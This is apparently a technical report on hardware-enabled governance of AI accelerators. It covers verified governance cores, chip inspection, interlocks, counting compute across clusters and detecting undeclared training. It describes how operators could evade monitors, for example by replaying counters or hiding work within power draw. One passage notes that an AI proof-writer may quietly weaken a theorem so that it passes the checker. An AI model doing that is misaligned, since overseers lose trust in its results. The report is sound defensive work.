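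Engineers measure circuits in gate equivalents, where one unit is the area of a simple logic gate. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025) puts the logic in Earl Grey at about 2.06 million gate equivalents, only 2.8 percent of which is the processor that runs the code. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) gives a slightly higher figure for the logic and adds 1.84 million for pre-built blocks such as memories. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, puts the full Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 gates, about 62 percent of them for cryptography and key handling.

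At roughly four transistors per gate, Caliptra's logic has less than 0.01% as many transistors as an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. The silicon therefore adds almost nothing to the chip's cost. The core should be small because that makes it easier to check, including its circuits, which are as permanent as the ROM. A hash-based signature check needs a hashing circuit but no large arithmetic unit, so the part of the core that accepts or rejects updates could be much smaller than either project's full design.

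### What they already contain

Caliptra's fixed code does most of what a governance core must do at start-up. According to the ROM specification (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*), the code checks the manufacturer's public keys against a hash in the fuses, rejects revoked keys and refuses firmware whose version number is too low. The manufacturer and the owner must both sign the firmware, each with two algorithms. This is a two-of-two quorum, so a *k*-of-*n* rule would mostly repeat checks the code already makes.

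Both projects can also derive device keys with DICE, generate random numbers and sign reports about the firmware a chip is running. Earl Grey has an alert handler that responds to security faults, and it runs two copies of its processor side by side to catch errors.

Neither has a gate on an accelerator's data path or a way to meter its work. Caliptra's timers depend on a frequency set by the surrounding chip, which isn't good enough for a license that expires. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, excludes from its threat model attacks that open the chip's package. Caliptra's core focuses on measuring and reporting, and leaves updates and recovery to other components on the grounds that an attacker with physical access could trivially defeat those functions wherever they were.

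Because a governance core has to resist the device's owner, it would also have to change some Caliptra design choices that are reasonable for a cloud company protecting its own servers. It would have to remove the fuse that turns off the check against old firmware and the ROM command that lets someone with the right credentials unlock debugging on a production chip. It would also have to include the circuit in the surrounding chip that delivers the fuse values to Caliptra at start-up. Those values include the hash of the manufacturer's keys, so a flaw in the delivery could replace the keys that everything else depends on.

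### What a proof costs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. For example, the check that blocks old firmware should accept an update if and only if its version number is at least as high as the stored one. If both numbers have 32 bits, there are 2^64 possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. A proof covers every pair in a few lines of logic.

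For software, the verifiers write a precise description of what the program should do and another of what each line of code does to the machine's memory. They then prove that the code can never produce a result that the first description rules out. Much of the work goes into invariants, facts that must stay true after every operation, such as "the stored version number never falls". A program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

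For circuits, engineers more often prove selected properties, such as "the gate never opens unless the signature check has passed". A tool searches for any reachable state that breaks the property. Outside firms do this for Caliptra, according to Bryankel, and Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on Nvidia's own on-chip controllers also appears to have formal proofs. Flaws can remain in anything the selected properties don't cover. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, records a flaw in version 2.1.0 of Caliptra's software that its developers fixed in 2.1.1.

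seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the standard reference for how much work a full proof takes. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that about 8,700 lines of C match their specification. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, and took about 20 person-years. That commonly cited total includes about nine person-years for tools and libraries that later projects can reuse. The proof of seL4 itself took 11, and the team expected that a similar kernel would need about six.

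The choice among these figures makes a large difference when scaling to other programs:

| Basis for the estimate | 2,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 person-years | 4.6 person-years | 230 person-years |
| The 11 for seL4 itself | 2.5 | 126 |
| The 6 expected for a similar kernel | 1.4 | 69 |

All three rows are based on the doubtful assumption that proof effort rises in proportion to program length. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, and a larger program has more of both. If effort rose with the square of the length, scaling from seL4's 20 person-years would give about one person-year for 2,000 lines and about 2,600 for 100,000 lines. Dividing a program into parts that can't interfere with one another keeps the effort closer to proportional, so a designer should insist on that division wherever the policy software needs proofs.

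The estimates for the small core could also be too low. Klein and colleagues assumed that the seL4 kernel's start-up code, assembly code and hardware were correct. A fixed core consists largely of start-up code that controls hardware directly, so its verifiers would have to prove much of what the seL4 team assumed. But they would have to do this only once, whereas policy software needs a new or repaired proof whenever someone changes it.

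### AI-written proofs

Writing the proof took most of the effort in seL4, and AI can now do much of that work. AI's mistakes matter less here than elsewhere in programming because the proof checker rejects any invalid step, so a wrong proof wastes computing time but doesn't make the chip less safe.

Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, 44 percent in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, where proofs are more explicit. The tasks were mostly short programs, so they are weak evidence of how models would do on a kernel, but models have improved a great deal since. Work on larger programs has also advanced. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with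 Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes a verified implementation of ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that a fixed core might contain.

People must still decide what the program should do, even if AI writes the proof. The seL4 team spent about four person-months on the abstract specification. If that effort scales with code length, a 2,000-line core would take about one person-month and a 100,000-line program nearly four person-years. The small core would also need a model of its hardware, and experts from every party would want to review the specification. If AI writes nearly all of the proof, it seems plausible that the small core would take six months to a year of human work in total, compared with 4.6 years at the seL4 team's rate.

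People would still have to read the exact statement that the AI proved. A model that can't prove a theorem may weaken it or add an assumption, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the altered theorem. The theorem and its assumptions are far shorter than the proof, so this review is feasible for a small core.

Because proofs now take less work, the reason for keeping the core small has changed. The limit used to be how much proof a team could write, but it is now closer to how much specification several suspicious governments can read and agree on. Teams also have less excuse for shipping an unverified core, since the same progress makes its flaws easier for attackers to find.

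### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification itself can be wrong. For example, a specification for updates might be "accept if at least five signatures are valid". This doesn't require the signatures to come from five different parties, so code that met it would let a single state sign five times and rewrite the policy. A proof that the code meets this specification would not reveal the problem. The designers can guard against such errors by also proving broader properties, such as "no four keyholders can change the policy", and by having people who did not write the specification try to break it.

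The proof also doesn't cover physical faults. It assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, but a voltage attack can make the processor skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature. Designers guard against such faults with redundancy. Code often repeats an important comparison, for example, and Caliptra's ML-DSA check reports success and failure as two 32-bit numbers that differ in every bit, so a single flipped bit can't turn one into the other.

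An ordinary proof assumes that the hardware never fails, so it cannot show that that redundancy helps. Under this assumption, a second comparison always agrees with the first, and a compiler, which translates the source code into instructions, may delete it as useless. The verifiers therefore need to check the final instructions as well as the source code, and to prove an additional claim, such as that skipping any single instruction cannot cause a wrongful acceptance. Even then, the proof covers only the faults they included.

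### Checking the manufactured chip

A factory could still make something other than the verified design. Anderson worried about a related problem, hidden "trap doors" in software, and wanted people with security clearances to write the critical parts in a secure environment. Rival states can't use that solution, since neither would trust the other's clearances. They have to check the product, and Petrie and colleagues also want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to gain confidence in the guarantee processor: compare scans of sampled chips with an open design, use reprogrammable logic, or have processors from several makers vote.

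#### Scanning sampled chips

An inspector scans a chip by stripping away its layers, photographing each one under an electron microscope and comparing the images with the published layout. If someone has altered the masks from which the factory prints every chip, one good scan is enough to find the change. If only some chips are altered, the inspector has to scan a random sample. Finding at least one altered chip with 95 percent probability takes about 300 scans if one chip in a hundred is altered, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

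Scanning at this level destroys the chip, so an inspector can't examine any chip that will stay in use. The inspector also has to choose the samples, preferably from installed devices, because a dishonest manufacturer would hand over clean ones. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against large-scale cheating but a poor one against a few hundred altered chips.

Small features are harder to check. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested the method on four chips with a total of 40 deliberate differences between chip and design. It found every difference on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometer chips but missed three on the 28-nanometer chip. AI accelerators use much finer processes, which is a strong argument for putting the fixed core on a separate chip made with an older process.

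A separate guarantee processor is easier to disconnect than a core inside the accelerator's own die. Petrie and Aarne add that a smuggler could divert accelerators before anyone attaches the processor. The connection between the two chips would also need protection.

The published design also has to include the layout, because an inspector needs a trustworthy drawing of each block to compare with its image. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish code that describes what the circuits do, but memories and other pre-built blocks usually come from the chip factory or its suppliers. Such blocks make up about 45 percent of Earl Grey's total area, according to 2024 figures.

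#### Reprogrammable logic

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip with a regular grid of small logic cells that a configuration file connects into a particular circuit after manufacture. The manufacturer doesn't know which cells will later check signatures, so it has trouble planting a backdoor in the right place. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving devices equivalent configurations with different layouts, which would make the attack even harder. The regular grid should also make irregularities easier to see in a scan.

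The drawback is that a permanent circuit, generally a proprietary one, has to load the configuration and check that it is genuine, and that circuit becomes the real fixed core. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes an attack that broke the encryption protecting configurations on a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs. Because the flaw was in the hardware, no update could fix it. An FPGA is therefore better suited to the guarantee processor's replaceable functions than to the check that decides which updates are valid.

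#### Several processors that vote

The parties could also buy guarantee processors from different makers, run the same program on all of them and compare the results. With three processors and a majority rule, a single processor with a backdoor can neither permit forbidden work nor stop permitted work. If the accelerator needs approval from all three, any one of them can sabotage it by refusing, a risk that Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. If it needs only one approval, a single processor with a backdoor can permit forbidden work.

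The benefit of voting depends on the makers being independent. If each processor has a 10 percent chance of containing a particular adversary's backdoor, and the chances are unrelated, the adversary has a 2.8 percent chance of controlling a majority. If all three makers use the same factory, that chance could be close to 10 percent. Three copies of one design also share its mistakes, so voting adds little protection against a bug in the common code or an error in the specification.

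Voting doesn't protect secrets, either. All three processors have access to the accelerator's data, and any one of them could leak it. That would undo the privacy that receipts are meant to give AI companies. A processor with a backdoor could hide stolen data in the random-looking parts of an encrypted message. The other two could detect this only if all three had to derive those parts in the same way.

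Voting can't be used to check the circuit that counts the votes. But a majority vote of three takes only a few logic gates, which a factory can make large enough to inspect reliably. If states must rely on a part that no state can check by other means, it should be this small. They could then build the signature check on an older manufacturing process, so that inspectors can scan it, and use voting only for the larger processors that run the policy.

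## What the policy software must see, compute and block

A correct core guarantees only that the accelerator runs under signed policy. Updates cannot add wiring, so every later rule has to work with the sensors and gates that a designer chose years earlier.

Suppose the signers decide to limit the size of AI models, and the guarantee processor can read an accelerator's network traffic but not its memory. New software could estimate a model's size from the traffic, but an operator could make the estimate wrong by splitting the model across chips differently. A reliable check would need hardware access to the memory, which would require new chips.

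The same goes for other rules that Petrie and colleagues hoped to support in 2024. To limit the amount of training data, the device has to measure all the data that enters it. To ensure that exported models run only on other flexHEG chips, it needs an encryption engine on every output path. To require a safety test midway through training, it needs a record of which operations ran and in what order.

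Adding every sensor that might ever be useful could create opportunities for misuse. With a path into memory, for example, a quorum could approve a future ruleset that inspects the owner's models. Leaving that path out of the hardware prevents this.

### What the guarantee processor can measure

Petrie and Aarne consider five main sources of data. One is the stream of kernels, the small programs that an accelerator receives from the ordinary processor managing it.

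| Source | Rules it could support | How an owner could defeat it | Hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Limits on model size or design; snapshots for auditors | Answer read requests with false data | A direct path into memory |
| Instructions (kernels) | Limits on the kind or amount of arithmetic | Make the accelerator do something other than it was told | A tap on the instruction path |
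| Network traffic | Limits on cluster size; tracing which chips contributed to a result | Route data around the tap | A tap on every path |
| Performance counters | Operation counts; telling training from other work | Report invented or recorded values | Counters and a protected way to read them |
| Power | Rough limits on work; telling training from other work | Disguise the work itself, since the reading is hard to forge | A sensor out of the owner's reach |

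Memory is the most informative source, but a separate device that reads it could receive false data. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, but the request may pass through several components, and a sophisticated owner could tamper with one of them.

Performance counters have a similar weakness because software under the operator's control normally reads them (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). The operator could replay readings from permitted work while forbidden work runs, and improving the software that interprets the readings would not prevent this.

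*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists what the hardware would have to provide before anyone could rely on such counters: a read path that the operator can't alter, readings signed with a key held in hardware, and secure boot for the monitoring program. Updates can change the program that interprets the readings, but they can't supply the protected read path.

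Using several sources makes cheating harder because the false readings have to be consistent with one another. This helps most when the sources don't share a weak component.

### How the interlock works

Network traffic is the easiest source to protect, because the hardware can force all of it through one place. That is the interlock's job. In outline, it handles data as follows:

1. Encrypted data arrives at the casing and waits in the interlock's buffer, a small temporary memory.
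2. An encryption engine decrypts the data and checks that it came unaltered from an approved device.
3. The guarantee processor reads some or all of it, along with any attached records, and updates its log.
4. If the policy allows, the interlock passes the data to the accelerator. Otherwise it holds or discards it.
5. Results leave by the same route in reverse. The guarantee processor attaches its own records, and the engine encrypts everything so that only approved devices can read it.

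Policy determines what the guarantee processor reads and what it lets through. The buffer, encryption engine and gate are permanent, and so is the absence of any other route.

The size of the buffer limits how long the policy software can hold data while checking it. At 900 gigabytes a second, holding the traffic for one millisecond takes 900 megabytes of buffer. The software can run quick checks, such as whether the sender has permission, before the data moves on. Slower checks have to run afterwards, when the software can no longer recall the data but can refuse the next transfer.

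After the gate closes, the accelerator can still compute with what it already has. Closing the gate is enough for most purposes, because a result that can't leave the casing is useless. But if the gate later reopens, the policy has to count the work done while it was closed.

#### Where to put it

The interlock could be a block on the accelerator's die, a chiplet (a small separate piece of silicon in the same package), part of the memory, or a separate device on the network. The closer it is to the arithmetic, the more it can observe and the faster it has to be. An Nvidia H100 can exchange about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with other accelerators over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads to the wider network.

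An interlock on the die is the hardest to bypass or tamper with, but it takes up space that the accelerator's own circuits could use. A chiplet beside the die has similar limits. The memory is an attractive location because every leading accelerator needs it and few companies can make it. An interlock there could also take snapshots of a model. However, current memory chips can do little or no computing, although the leading manufacturers are trying to add this ability.

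Petrie and Aarne prefer the network interface controller, which connects a server to the data center's network. Modern controllers already contain programmable processors and encryption engines that handle up to 100 gigabytes a second, and a data center can swap in one from another maker.

An interlock in the network controller misses traffic that never reaches the network. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 accelerators in a rack communicate over NVLink, so the interlock can't detect how they divide the work. The rack also has separate connections for storage, the internet and maintenance, which need guarding too because traffic can bypass the interlock through any unguarded connection.

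The blind spot inside the rack matters little for limits on the largest training runs. At the H100's peak rate of 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations a second, 72 chips would need 22 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a rack of newer chips would still need years. The blind spot is much more serious for rules about running a finished model or adapting a small one, because one rack is more than enough to do either.

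#### Treating the accelerator as a black box

An interlock can enforce some rules by checking only what goes into the accelerator, what comes out and which devices are at either end. Accelerator designers would therefore have to reveal less about how their chips work, and the same interlock could work with a new or foreign chip. A cluster-size limit suits this approach well because it depends entirely on which chips can exchange data.

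However, a black-box interlock can't detect what a chip computes between receiving and sending data. A chip training a model and a chip multiplying random numbers can look the same if they exchange similar amounts of data. Rules about what a chip computes need one of the other sources, or a declaration from the owner that the guarantee processor can check.

### Encrypting the links between chips

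Encryption lets the guarantee processors control which accelerators can work together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then obtains the public keys of its recipients, either from an outside authority that approves the connection or from a table stored on the device. It generates a random session key, encrypts it separately for each approved recipient and sends it. Both ends then use the session key for the data, because public-key encryption is too slow.

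A cluster limit is then a rule about how many devices may receive keys. Some network switches add up data as it passes through them to speed up training. Such a switch also needs a guarantee processor to decrypt the data.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, which saves work when a chip broadcasts the same data to many others. But anyone who breaks into one recipient can read everything its senders transmit and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting the forgery by having each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key.

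#### What encryption costs

The proposed method, AES-GCM, encrypts data and also shows whether anyone has altered it. With a 256-bit key, the encryption takes 14 rounds of about four operations each, which Petrie and Aarne round to 50 operations per byte. Checking for alterations adds half as much again, for a total of about 75. They compare this with the H100's peak rate:

| Traffic encrypted | Gigabytes per second | Operations per second | Share of 1.98 × 10^15 |
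|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to memory | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

(Their PCIe calculation prints the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the result is right for 128 gigabytes a second.)

These shares are only a rough guide to the energy and chip area required, because the H100 reaches its peak rate on matrix-multiplication circuits that are unsuited to AES. A dedicated encryption engine could be far more efficient. It can also prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, so it adds almost no delay. Bandwidth is the harder problem, because encrypting all NVLink traffic would take nine engines as fast as those in today's best network controllers, and a later update can't add engines.

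If the engines are too slow, the devices can authenticate a random sample of the traffic. The sender and recipient share a secret sequence that determines which blocks carry a real authentication code and which carry a fake one. If the recipient checks one block in a hundred, someone who alters 300 blocks has about a 5 percent chance of escaping notice, but someone who alters only one has a 99 percent chance. The devices must therefore always authenticate the blocks that carry operation counts or other records. This scheme leaves the blocks unencrypted, so an unapproved device could read them.

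### Counting operations across a cluster

A limit on the total operations in a training run is harder to enforce than a limit on cluster size, because thousands of chips contribute to the same model. An owner could also describe one large run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne address this by counting every operation that could have influenced a piece of data, however the owner describes the job.

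Adding up totals doesn't work because it can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 operations.

The solution is for each interlock to keep a separate count for every chip:

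1. The accelerator switches off for long enough to lose everything in its memory.
2. When it restarts, the interlock creates a new random session number and sets that session's count to zero.
3. The interlock raises this count as its own accelerator works.
4. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its whole log in front.
5. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that it doesn't already have. For the others, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

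In the example, chip B sends back a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Chip A already has 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's 1,000, and the sum is 3,000. The rule keeps the higher of two counts for the same session instead of adding them, so data can travel around the cluster any number of times without inflating the total.

#### The size of the log

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number, 12 for the count and one bit to mark the type of source. A million entries therefore take about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. The count needs more than 8 bytes because an 8-byte count would overflow in under three hours at the H100's peak rate.

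Sending 30 megabytes takes about 33 microseconds over a 900-gigabyte-a-second link and 0.3 milliseconds at 100 gigabytes a second. The extra 30 megabytes add 3 percent to the traffic of a one-gigabyte transfer but double that of a 30-megabyte one. Chips that exchange small messages many times a second would need a shorter log. Intermediate devices could combine the counts for a group of chips, as long as no chip belongs to two groups.

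If the interlock sends the log first and the data takes a while to follow, the accelerator could do more work that affects the end of the data but doesn't appear in the log. To prevent this, the interlock can add an allowance for the extra work to its own count in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. It must also hold back new incoming data until the transfer ends.

#### Data from outside

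An owner could also try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. The interlock can't distinguish the model from other data, so the log has to record the size and hash of any data loaded from outside.

The policy can then require an explanation for the data. An auditor might sign the hash after checking a sample of the data, or the policy might accept only data whose hash an auditor recorded at least three months earlier. If each run stops at 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 takes ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, so the waits alone take 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) The policy could allow small amounts of unexplained data if it limits the running total.

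A delay of a few seconds may be enough for parallel runs, since chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. The interlock could impose this delay by holding outside data in its buffer, if the designer made the buffer large enough.

#### What is fixed and what is policy

| Part of the counting scheme | Fixed hardware | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting local work | Counters or another measurement | How to weight different kinds of operation |
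| Starting a session | Random numbers; a power-off that really clears memory | When a restart is required |
| Sharing logs | Encryption engine, keys and enough memory | Log format and grouping of chips |
| Handling outside data | Hashing engine, buffer and clock | Approved auditors, delays and free allowance |
| Enforcing the limit | Gate on the data path | The limit itself |

The scheme can count too many operations or too few. It counts everything a job's chips have done since they last restarted toward that job, including unrelated work, so operators would want to restart the chips between jobs. It also misses work that never leads to a message. If a thousand chips each attempt a problem and check their own answers, and only the successful ones send anything, the other chips' operations don't appear in the result's log.

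### Where each chip's own count comes from

All of this depends on the interlock having an accurate count of the operations its own accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking the count from performance counters, the kernels or power use. Counters are accurate only if the accelerator reports its work correctly, and kernels only if it follows its instructions. Power use is harder to fake, but it is a poor measure of computation.

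Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work an operator could do on Nvidia's A100 while keeping total energy use consistent with the declared work. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers that take more energy to process. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy than expected and use the difference for hidden work.

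The team built runs that hid work equal to 41 percent of the machine's capacity, even when the verifier knew the declared work's number format. Their upper bound on hidden work was 116 percent of capacity. The bound can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

The bound falls to 5.9 percent under demanding conditions. The verifier must be able to rerun the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed and memory use. The hidden work must also resemble one of two language-model computations that the team measured, and the chip must already be warm. Rerunning the work barely helps if the verifier can't observe the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no way for an outside inspector to do so today. A sensor inside the casing could measure it, which is a good reason to build one into the fixed core even if no current rule requires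 one.

The interlock can also make a cruder count that requires no trust in the accelerator, by multiplying the chip's peak speed by the time since it restarted. The chip can't have done more operations than that, but if it averages 40 percent of its peak, the count would be 2.5 times the real number. For a limit of 10^26 operations, a regulator could allow for the error by raising the limit. The overcount would most affect owners whose chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

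### Declaring and rechecking the work

An owner who objects to such a crude count could declare what the accelerator is doing and let the guarantee processor check it. The declaration is a compute graph, which lists each operation and the data it used and produced. A typical entry might be "multiply these two matrices and store the result here". Policy software can use the graph to work out the number of operations, the size of the model or whether training is taking place.

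A static declaration describes the whole job before it starts, so the policy can reject the job without wasting computing time. But in many recent models, the parts used vary from word to word and can't be listed in advance. A dynamic declaration instead records each operation as it happens.

Dynamic declarations also avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A policy that reads only code will therefore misjudge some programs or leave them undecided. A record of what a program did is finite, and software can check it.

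But the record can be large. Petrie and Aarne assume each chip runs ten kernels a second and records one kilobyte for each, or 10 kilobytes a second. Over a 54-day training run, each chip would produce 47 gigabytes, which it could store. But 100,000 chips would together produce a gigabyte every second, so no single device could hold the whole graph, and the guarantee processors would have to analyze it in pieces. Ten kernels a second is also a low estimate, since accelerators often run hundreds or thousands.

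#### Checking that the work took place

The guarantee processor can verify a declaration by redoing a random part of the work. When an accelerator multiplies two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns, it performs about 1.1 trillion operations. Each number in the result depends on one row and one column, so rechecking it takes 16,384 operations. If 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

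The guarantee processor must choose which numbers to check after the accelerator has committed to an answer, for example by sending a hash of the full result. Otherwise the accelerator could calculate only those numbers and skip the rest of the work.

Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor as fast as one of the 192 compute units they count on a Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. It could then redo 1/192 of the chip's work, or about 0.5 percent. If it picked whole kernels at random, it would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false result after about 575 kernels had returned false results. At ten such kernels a second, that would take about a minute.

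This target seems higher than necessary. A processor a thousand times slower would need about 16 hours to reach the same confidence, which is still short compared with a training run of several weeks. A small processor is also easier to inspect. The faster processor matters mainly if the policy has to stop a short violation while it is happening.

#### Rounding errors

The same computation can give slightly different answers each time it is run, even when nobody cheats, because computers round after each addition and accelerators don't always add in the same order. A check that tolerates small differences can therefore miss some cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that much of this tolerance is unnecessary when a chip is running a finished model. If the operator records the chip model, the exact AI model, the software versions,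 how the chips divide the work and how many requests they process together, a verifier can usually reproduce the output exactly.

Cankaya reproduced the calculations of four Nvidia accelerators on ordinary processors by imitating every rounding step. For one part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The method failed only for a few programs in which parts of the chip add to the same total in an order that changes from run to run. This problem is more common in training, which the study didn't cover, but developers can avoid it.

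*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which a secure processor redoes a small random sample of training steps and stops the run if a result differs from the original by more than a set tolerance. The system enforces a privacy guarantee rather than a limit on computing, but it divides the work the same way a flexHEG does.

Random checks are unlikely to catch rare false claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an operator could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Every step would pass except at the joins, which a random sample would probably miss. The guarantee processor should therefore always check that each step starts from the data the previous step ended with, which it can do by comparing hashes.

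Rechecking also can't show that the chip did nothing else. If declared work fills 90 percent of an A100's 16-bit capacity, the remaining time is enough for hidden 8-bit work equal to 20 percent of that capacity, because the chip runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. Declarations are most useful when they account for nearly all of a chip's time.

### Recognizing work that nobody declared

Policy software can also try to identify the work from its side effects. Several teams tested this on real accelerators in 2026, and it succeeds nearly every time when nobody is trying to disguise the work.

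Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the software to recognize them. The software caught every disguise it had been retrained to recognize. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when a cheater who had studied an earlier version of the software used a new disguise.

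Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200 and identified training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stands out because the model's weights change at the end of each step, which causes a brief dip in power. They tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small updates with a lot of inference. The software caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time once the team added a rule that looked for the dip.

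Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used software to flag anything that didn't resemble the declared work. Although the software had been given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained it. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

This method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and gave no sign of a fault. The experiment used one chip, a very small model and only three kinds of declared work, far fewer kinds than a commercial data center would have.

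False alarms are a bigger obstacle to automatic enforcement than these accuracy figures suggest. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's software mislabeled about 3 percent of other work as training, which would mean nearly 90 mistakes per chip per day if it classified the work every 30 seconds and the errors were spread evenly. A regulator could reduce these numbers by waiting for repeated alarms or combining evidence from many chips, but a policy that halted a chip at every alarm would be unusable. These methods are better suited to deciding where inspectors should look.

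If the guarantee processor keeps its measurements, a later version of the policy software can search them for disguised workloads that the earlier version missed. An operator who fears punishment therefore has to evade detection by future versions as well as the current one. This doesn't deter an operator who only needs to finish one training run.

### What no policy on the chip can decide

Policy software can't determine some facts from the data that passes through an accelerator, however good the sensors are. The most important of these is what the user intends. A team that trains a model on virus genomes to design vaccines may run exactly the same operations as one that wants to design a weapon, and if they do, better software can't tell them apart.

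The same problem affects rules that seem purely technical. In one of Kimpson's tests, the chip trained a model but discarded every change to it. The monitor still flagged the run because the electrical current matched that of training. Reinforcement learning presents the opposite problem. A model learns partly by generating large numbers of answers, so much of the work looks like inference, and the signers would have to decide whether to count that work as training.

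For such questions, a chip can at most check for a signature from people who have investigated. Policy might block training on a dataset without an auditor's approval, for example. The hash would show that the data is what the auditor saw, but the chip cannot determine whether the auditor was right to approve it.

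## Protecting the core against physical tampering

An owner with physical access to a device can get around the rules without forging a signature or fooling the policy software. The owner could disconnect a separate guarantee processor and run the accelerator alone, or read the device's secret key and use it to sign false reports. The fixed core therefore includes a casing around the silicon, with sensors and usually a way to respond to a break-in.

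Electronic pairing makes it harder to disconnect the guarantee processor from the accelerator. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggested linking each accelerator cryptographically to one guarantee processor, so that the accelerator can't operate without it. But the circuit that checks for the paired processor is on the accelerator, where an owner with laboratory equipment could try to alter it.

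The security features on current chips don't solve this problem. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's work so the machine's operator can't read it. But according to Petrie and Aarne, as of 2025 Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Academic researchers reported that year that physical access was enough to defeat similar protections on Intel and AMD server processors.

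### Tamper evidence or tamper response

Tamper evidence is enough if inspectors can visit the devices and a violation won't do irreparable harm before they arrive. Both conditions usually hold for verification. A tamper-evident casing needs no battery or means of disabling the chip. Inspectors of nuclear material already use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and most data centers have cameras too. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting such methods to AI data centers would take two to ten person-years.

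Seals are imperfect, and some Cold War designs can reportedly be defeated. Secretly defeating the seals on a large share of the chips in a data center would be much harder. As with scanning chips, about 300 random checks are enough to catch an owner who has opened one device in a hundred, or about 600 if inspectors recognize only half of the defeated seals. Unlike the scans, these checks leave the device usable, so inspectors can do many of them. But inspectors need to know where every device is, and an owner could report a few opened ones as lost.

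For enforcement, the casing has to respond to a break-in. Erasing the device's secrets protects any AI models on it and prevents forged reports. The accelerator could still calculate, though, so a rule that binds the owner requires permanent disablement. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

- Large capacitors can send a destructive voltage through critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the accelerator's main die, so it could work with existing designs.
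- Designers can scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and make its circuits stop working once the antifuses connect. This is highly effective, but it has to be part of the chip's design from the start. The interim report left open whether an attacker could repair antifuses at scale.
- A small electrical pulse can ignite nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental method, and it complicates manufacturing and raises safety concerns.

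An attacker's obvious first step is to cut the power, so the tamper sensors need a battery. In the interim report's design, the tamper response triggers if the battery also runs out. A smuggler can't defeat the sensors by waiting for the battery to run down, but an honest owner will lose a chip left in a warehouse for too long.

### How much to put inside one casing

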